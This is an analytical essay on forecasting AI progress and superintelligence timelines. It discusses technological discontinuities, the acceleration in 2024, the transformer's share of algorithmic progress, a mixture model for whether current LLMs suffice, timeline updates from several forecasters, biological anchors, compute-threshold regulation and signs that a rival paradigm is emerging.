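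The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities in a different sample of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. Its author suggests that perhaps a third of these would pass a stricter test like the one for large robust jumps, which would lower the rate to 8 percent.

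These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. A century of progress is a sensible threshold for explosives, which had improved slowly for a thousand years, but at the current rate a century of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 1,400 points, and a far smaller jump would change the world. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the two AI trends it examined, chess programs and image recognition. Grace (2020) says that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Three years of progress at today's pace would be 42 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. A jump like AlexNet, the best-known shift in AI's recent history, could therefore count as continuous in this study and still make a forecast badly wrong.

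A new technology can also change the rate of progress. After the discovery of a new family of superconductors in 1986 and 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Sharp changes of rate occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and Grace found that in 14 of those 15 trends, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should be slower to assume that the old rate will return.

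Anyone who tracked the right measure could have seen some jumps coming. Aeroplanes had steadily gained speed and range for 16 years before one first crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919. It was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped once planes could compete for it. A rival to LLMs could cause a similar jump if it improved for years on robots or simulations and then became good enough at language to enter the usual tests. This would fit Christiano's prediction that people will see the newcomer approaching, but it would still surprise a forecaster who extrapolated only the best LLM scores.

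### The change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models provide a recent test. Ho and colleagues checked how well they would have predicted the next year's progress by extrapolating their capability scores in September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The forecast would have been slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose the worst possible moment for the test, so they would expect a smaller error from an ordinary starting date.

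A forecast error that looks small on a chart can amount to more than a year of progress. Before April 2024, the best score had been rising by 0.352 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, so at the old rate the best score would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025. GPT-5 actually scored 2.65, which the old rate would not have reached until about November 2026. This is a harsher test than the one Ho and colleagues ran, because a line fitted in September 2024 would have included some of that summer's faster progress.

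Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of improvement. The best fit placed one in April 2024, after which the rate rose to 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI later estimated a similar increase for its index, about 90 percent. But when Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. The increase they measured also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Growth in time horizons also sped up in the same period, but both results rely on many of the same models, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

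The bend's date is evidence against crediting reasoning models with the acceleration, because o1 came out five months later. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the acceleration to a broader change that included more reinforcement learning, more elaborate later training and better infrastructure for scaling. The bend may also be partly an artefact of the fitting method. If the data jump in September, fitting two straight lines that have to meet may place the bend some months earlier.

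*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* presents the bend as evidence that AI alternates between long periods of gradual improvement and sudden leaps, as species do in one theory of evolution. One bend in a few years of data can't establish that pattern, and this one is a change in slope rather than a leap. At most, it shows that forecasts can stay roughly right for a year through such a change, then get steadily worse if nobody updates the slope.

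### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms have come mostly from many incremental changes. If so, a single new idea is unlikely to disturb the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes tested individually improved efficiency by less than 2 times, and together with the switch to the transformer they improved it by only 7.9 times at small scale.

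Much of the difference may come from improvements that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from replacing algorithm A with A′ as a function f(C), where training A′ with compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training A with compute C. For many improvements f is roughly constant, so they save about the same fraction of compute at any scale, but for others f rises with C, so they save a larger fraction as compute grows.

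The transformer was one of these. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. In experiments with models of up to 29 million parameters, the transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at a fairly poor level of performance and a 29-fold advantage at a better one. The researchers extrapolated this to a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels. They then estimated the gains at about 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives their shares on a logarithmic scale.

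| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes combined | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total is about 3,360 times, well short of 22,000. The transformer estimate is also extrapolated a long way from tiny models, so small errors in the slopes would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's scaling.

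Other work points to data instead of architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the effect of updating the model, from GPT-2's design to the more recent OLMo-2's, with the effect of updating the training text, from a 2019 collection to a 2025 one. Most of the gain came from the text. Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that work on models therefore mattered much less. Their comparison also started from a transformer, so it could not measure what the transformer itself contributed.

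If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a trend can be smooth even though it depends on one big invention. The transformer appeared in 2017, but its advantage kept growing as developers bought more compute. From the outside, this looked like a steady supply of new ideas. The transformer became part of the trend, as Alexander would predict, but progress would have been considerably slower without it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 352-fold gain in efficiency equals about two and a half years of growth. Extending the trend for another decade may therefore implicitly assume another discovery of this kind.

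### Charts drawn after the winner is known

People usually draw smooth historical curves in hindsight, through the approaches that succeeded, so these curves have the same selection problem as Farmer and Lafond's price data. A chart of language models runs from LSTMs to transformers because transformers succeeded. In 2016, a forecaster could not have known which approach's trend to extrapolate, or whether any of the trends would continue.

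Suppose that whenever an approach reaches its limits, there is a 60 percent chance that a replacement arrives in time to keep progress going. About 22 percent of technologies (0.6³) would then get through three such shifts. But someone who looked only at technologies with long, unbroken records would find that a replacement had arrived in time at every shift, and might conclude that the chance was close to 100 percent.

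Some technologies stall. After the Egyptians built the great pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years. Jet aircraft repeatedly broke speed records until 1976, when an American SR-71 set the record for crewed jets that still stands. In both cases people could have gone further but had little reason to pay for it. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to continue, which makes this kind of stall less likely, though they could spend heavily and still not make the discovery they need.

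The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers trained with more compute every year. These models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the design cuts the compute needed by the same factor of two at every size. A trend that starts from a superseded approach can therefore include rapid gains that developers who already use transformers won't get again.

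Besides selection, frontier curves are smooth partly because they track the best model at each date, whatever its design, so the failure of one approach affects them less than it would affect a curve for that approach alone. But this only helps if a competing approach is close behind. As far as outsiders know, every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index has been some kind of transformer, so the index's steady rise is poor evidence that it would stay smooth through a change of architecture. The index also leaves out models that fail nearly every test, so even a gradually improving rival to LLMs might not appear on it until shortly before overtaking them.

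## How does this uncertainty enter forecasts of superintelligence?

A forecast of superintelligence (ASI) has to combine a pace question with a success question. If developers can reach ASI by extending today's LLMs, the date depends mainly on how fast LLMs improve. If they can't, it depends on when somebody finds a replacement and how fast the replacement improves. A forecaster can estimate the two cases separately and weight them:

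P(ASI by year T) = s × P₁(T) + (1 − s) × P₂(T)

Here s is the probability that the current paradigm, including evolutions such as continual learning, is enough to reach ASI. P₁ is the probability of ASI by year T if it is enough, and P₂ is the probability if ASI needs a new paradigm.

Suppose P₁ is 80 percent for 2035. This table gives the total chance of ASI by then for two values of s and two of P₂:

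| Chance that the current paradigm suffices (s) | Total if P₂ is 50% | Total if P₂ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 59% |

Raising s from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 12 points in one column and 28 in the other, because the total changes by the change in s times the difference between P₁ and P₂. The dispute over whether LLMs are a dead end therefore matters much more to someone who thinks a new paradigm would take decades than to someone who expects one soon. P₂ is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it concerns an approach with no track record.

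The table shows 59 percent twice, so two forecasters could agree on that figure while disagreeing about both LLMs and their replacements. If LLMs then stalled so badly that both gave up on them, one's forecast would fall to 50 percent and the other's to 10 percent.

Critics of LLMs do disagree this much about P₂. Sarma and colleagues group experts by their views on scaling. Those who think scaling is nearly enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs targeted innovations tend to say the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think it faces fundamental limits tend to say the 2050s or later. LeCun is among the best-known critics of LLMs, yet in 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. His central estimate is closer to that of LLM enthusiasts than to that of the most sceptical critics.

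### A model that extends the trend

The most detailed public forecasts of ASI come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute developers need to automate coding fully. It then simulates how automated coding speeds up AI research, how AI systems acquire "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and how quickly they improve once they do all the research themselves. The last milestone is ASI, which the model defines as an AI that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

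Nearly all of this detail concerns P₁. The group leaves each forecaster to judge whether the current paradigm can reach AGI. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised the possibility of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes, but also wondered what the slope was to begin with. The group cites the Lindy rule in saying it would not confidently extend this trend for thirty years, although its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

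Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most lists of things LLMs can't do, because developers have overcome so many of the listed limitations. He does take seriously their difficulty with learning continually and with learning from little data. He thinks much larger versions of current systems could plausibly automate AI research even with both limitations, and that paradigm shifts would soon follow.

If so, P₂ itself depends on LLMs. Suppose they can't become superintelligent but have a 60 percent chance of automating AI research in time to help. Suppose also that the chance of ASI by 2035 is 70 percent if they do and 10 percent if they don't. Then

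P₂ = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 percent

With a 20 percent chance of automation, P₂ is only 22 percent. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view that LLMs can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own replacement. If that view is right, P₂ stays near 10 percent no matter how fast LLMs improve at programming.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median about a year and a half later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He moved the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. The possibility that AI needs a discovery nobody has made affects this late part of the distribution most, where the forecast depends more on judgement than on the simulation.

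### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The group changed its forecast dates several times within a year. In January 2026, its new forecast put superintelligence at 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

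Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2 after one doubling and 3 after another. This measure is closer to the outcome they want to predict, though it still describes the current paradigm.

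In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this milestone only a 50 percent chance before 2029.

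*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75 percent, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Before accounting for any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

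An automated researcher is also not an ASI. In December 2025 Lifland estimated a 60 percent chance that ASI would arrive within three years of full coding automation. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how fast LLMs are improving, so it bears most directly on P₁. It raises P₂ only if LLMs can do the kind of research that finds new paradigms.

### Greenblatt's odds

Few forecasters give a numerical estimate of s, but Greenblatt came close in his exchange with Byrnes. He estimated a 65 percent chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, developers will have reached it basically by scaling LLMs. By AGI he meant the full automation of AI research, and he counted reinforcement learning on top of an LLM as scaling. He could hardly imagine revising his estimate below 30 percent or above 90 percent. For ASI he guessed about 30 percent and said he was even more confused.

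The 65 percent is not quite s, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2035. Early arrivals are more likely to come from the faster route. By Bayes' rule, the share of early arrivals that come from the current paradigm is

s × P₁ / (s × P₁ + (1 − s) × P₂)

When the formula is applied to AGI, if P₁ is 80 percent and P₂ is 50 percent, a share of 65 percent implies that s is 54 percent. If P₂ is instead 10 percent, the same share implies that s is only 19 percent. A forecaster could therefore think LLMs will probably fall short of AGI and still expect any AGI built in the next few years to be an LLM.

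The estimate should also change as time passes. Another participant in the exchange argued for judging LLMs by 2030 or 2032, when growth in compute must slow and easily available text will have run out. If LLMs have not automated AI research by then, he would count that as strong evidence that progress needs a new paradigm. Suppose s starts at 50 percent and P₁ is again 80 percent for ASI by 2035. If 2035 passes without ASI, s should fall to 18 percent when P₂ is 10 percent, and to 29 percent when P₂ is 50 percent. The fall is smaller in the second case because ASI by 2035 was then as likely as not even if it needed a new paradigm.

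### Broad distributions

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Many of these people also have wide ranges of their own. These are some of the forecasts he reports, together with two from the other sources:

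| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 2032 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria, which are easier than many | about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
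| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The medians leave out most of what the forecasters believe. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year is 2028, although he gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Ord's interval runs from 3 years to 100. Ord suggests a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that he has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

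A mixture of two branches naturally produces this shape. The percentages below are invented, with s set at one half.

| ASI by | If the current paradigm suffices | If a new paradigm is needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 3% | about 22% |
| 2035 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 2050 | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% | 87% |

The overall median is about 2039, close to Ord's, though he doesn't derive his distribution this way. The median describes neither possibility well, because by 2039 the current paradigm will almost certainly have succeeded if it ever will, while a new one probably still won't have. The later ASI arrives, the more likely it is to come from a new paradigm. In this example, the chance that it does is 7 percent if ASI arrives before 2030, 63 percent if it arrives between 2035 and 2050, and 91 percent if it arrives between 2050 and 2100.

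The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts that shows a similar spread. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert in the 2025 round expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. Solving one of these problems is a much more precise target than AGI, so vague definitions can't explain the whole disagreement.

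A forecast as broad as 3 to 100 years has a drawback, because almost nothing that happens in the next decade could prove it wrong. It may still be the honest answer. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

### Biological anchors

Some forecasters try to avoid choosing a paradigm by finding a quantity that any paradigm would need. An early method was to estimate how many operations the human brain performs per second, then predict when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029.

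Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimated the computation needed to train, rather than run, a system like the brain. She also forecast improvements in algorithms, which reduce the computation required. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was around 2050.

The calculation is simple once the requirement is known. If training needs M times the effective compute of today's largest run, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

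log M / log g

If M is a million, the wait is 20 years when effective compute doubles every year and 6 years when it grows tenfold every year. If the requirement turns out to be 1,000 times higher, the wait grows by 10 years in the slow case and 3 years in the fast case.

Computing power and algorithms improved faster than the method's users had expected. Davidson later built a model on the same kind of requirement and got 2040, but the AI Futures Project finds that the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The requirement is also very uncertain, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in the assumed efficiency of biology could move the forecast by decades.

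A deeper problem is that the method assumes researchers will have found a suitable learning algorithm by the time they can afford the computing power to train it. This is reasonable for an LLM that only needs to be larger, but for a new paradigm it means assuming that the paradigm will work, which is the question at issue.

The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, because Moravec and Kurzweil expected human-level AI far sooner than most of their contemporaries. But the first date Moravec predicted for it has passed, and nobody can judge the other predictions until it arrives.

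### Erdil's estimate of the search

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tries to account for the search for the algorithm. He thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI systems already do with some competence. For tasks they can't do at all, he would reason from how hard the task is and what resources the brain uses to do it.

Erdil gives examples of forecasts that stayed too close to existing systems. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included neither programming nor mathematics. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. He started from the roughly 20 percent of tasks that LLMs might affect, assumed that automation would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, and expected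 companies to save about 15 percent of the cost of these tasks. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for slightly better LLMs but not for systems that can do new kinds of work.

His alternative starts from the fact that the brain exists. For any cognitive task a person can do, he argues, four resources should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run it
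- about 10^24 operations to train it, which is roughly what a brain performs in 30 years
- as much training data as a person receives in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 megabytes, the approximate limit set by the human genome, and takes far less than 10^45 operations to find

The last number comes from physical limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Developers already have the first three resources for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm.

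Erdil supposes that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total by early 2025, and that this total would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030. He treats every order of magnitude between the current total and 10^45 as equally likely to be the one in which the search succeeds. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 orders of magnitude left and developers will cover three of them by 2030, so the chance of success is

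3/15 = 20 percent

Starting from 10^26 gives 3/19, or about 16 percent. He then halves the 20 percent to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation than a brain uses.

This estimate of the chance of a discovery depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same method would give 60 percent. Developers also use most of their compute to train and run LLMs, and much of this may not test new learning algorithms. The estimate covers improved LLMs as well as replacements for them, so a forecaster can't use it directly as P₂.

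### Many copies of one AGI

ASI might not require a new paradigm, even if no single AI system ever becomes much more intelligent than a person. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with large groups of experts, and many copies of one system might together meet that definition. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run 10 billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

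If the ten-year problem in their example occupies 50,000 experts, it takes 500,000 years of work. To finish it in one year, a developer would need 500,000 copies working at human speed, or 50,000 working ten times faster. Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its developer can run only 1,000 copies at human speed. If that number grew tenfold each year, the developer could run 500,000 copies after about 2.7 years. If investment stopped growing, and better hardware and algorithms alone multiplied the number by 4 each year, reaching 500,000 would take about 4.5 years.

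This argument relies on trends in hardware and efficiency, which forecasters can extrapolate, but it has several weak points. Some work can't be divided among copies. If a fifth of the ten-year project must be done in sequence, no number of human-speed copies can finish it in less than two years. Faster copies would help, except when they have to wait for an experiment. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking an answer could be little better than one. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems may each need much more compute, and that developers may use much of the new capacity for research instead of running copies.

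A million copies of a good researcher might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI but not the AI Futures Project's, which requires a wide gap over the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. This difference in definitions may be one reason Greenblatt gives 65 percent for AGI and 30 percent for ASI, since the two probabilities should be closer if many copies of an AGI count as ASI. The argument from copying also starts with an AGI, so it doesn't help if developers need a new paradigm to build the first one.

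### Rules based on training compute

Some policies assume one branch. For example, a rule that applies only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute assumes that dangerous capabilities will need that much. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that such rules appeal to regulators because compute is easier to observe than ability. But they call compute thresholds crude, because the same amount of compute can produce very different systems and developers can design training runs to stay just below the threshold.

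Suppose a rule applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Zholus and colleagues' largest robot model used about a thousandth of that. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could learn on one gaming graphics card, a year of training at around 10^14 operations per second would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/30,000 of the threshold. Even within the current paradigm, the rule would weaken over time. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, then four years later developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 10^24.

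Rules based on what a system can do, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a pathogen, would apply to any paradigm. Some leading developers already use such criteria in their safety policies. But someone has to test a system before these rules can be applied, and a small group with an unfamiliar design might go unnoticed. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which LLM developers to examine, as long as regulators don't treat everything below it as safe.

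Burdensome rules could also affect which paradigm succeeds. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs favour large established companies over start-ups. Many groups trying to replace LLMs are start-ups, so a badly designed rule could make their work harder while leaving the current leaders in place.

### Planning for several dates

Ord recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if it comes soon. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. People who already work on AI risks may do too much, and neglect projects that take years to produce results.

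Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its value. A project that would otherwise do twice as much good as a quicker alternative is still the better choice after this loss. But he adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now because so few people do it.

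The best policy can also depend on when superintelligence arrives. Export controls on advanced chips may slow China's AI developers for some years, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and China could be ahead by 2035. Ord says the White House considered this effect while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

Technical safety researchers face the same choice. Methods for checking the written reasoning of LLMs would be most useful if ASI came soon, because it would then be more likely to come from the current paradigm. In the invented example above, the current paradigm accounts for 93 percent of arrivals before 2030 but only 9 percent of those after 2050. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in what would be useful under any paradigm, such as technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate new systems, and forums where countries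 can coordinate.

### Signs that a rival is starting to work

A forecaster who can't estimate P₂ well can still decide which results would change the estimate. How much a result should change it depends on how often an approach that will fail would produce the same result. Suppose a rival approach has a 5 percent chance of eventually replacing LLMs. An approach that will succeed passes a certain trial half the time, and one that will fail passes it 10 percent of the time. A pass should then raise the forecast from 5 to 21 percent, and a second, independent pass should raise it to 57 percent. A demonstration that almost any competent team could arrange should hardly change the forecast.

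A good test is therefore one that promising ideas usually fail if they don't end up working. One is whether another laboratory can reproduce the result in its own code, since many improvements to the transformer disappeared at that stage. Another is whether a scaling law fitted to small versions correctly predicts the performance of one a hundred times larger. A third is whether the new approach matches an LLM trained with similar compute on a task that the new approach's inventors did not choose. It would also be strong evidence if a leading LLM developer moved a large share of its compute to the new approach, because the developer would be giving up improvements it could otherwise expect.

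Evidence about LLMs bears on s. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Higher scores alone would be weak evidence, since both sides expect them. The current paradigm is more likely to suffice if the resulting models also become reliable at unfamiliar problems that need many steps, and less likely to if they remain brittle despite the extra compute.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making policies that take effect automatically when AI passes such a milestone. AI has already passed several that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. They prefer to track several indicators continuously, including performance on new reasoning problems, the share of AI research that AI does, and the cost of the largest training runs. The indicators in their table mostly describe the leading LLMs, so someone who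 wants early warning of a different paradigm also needs to follow fields such as robotics and game-playing.
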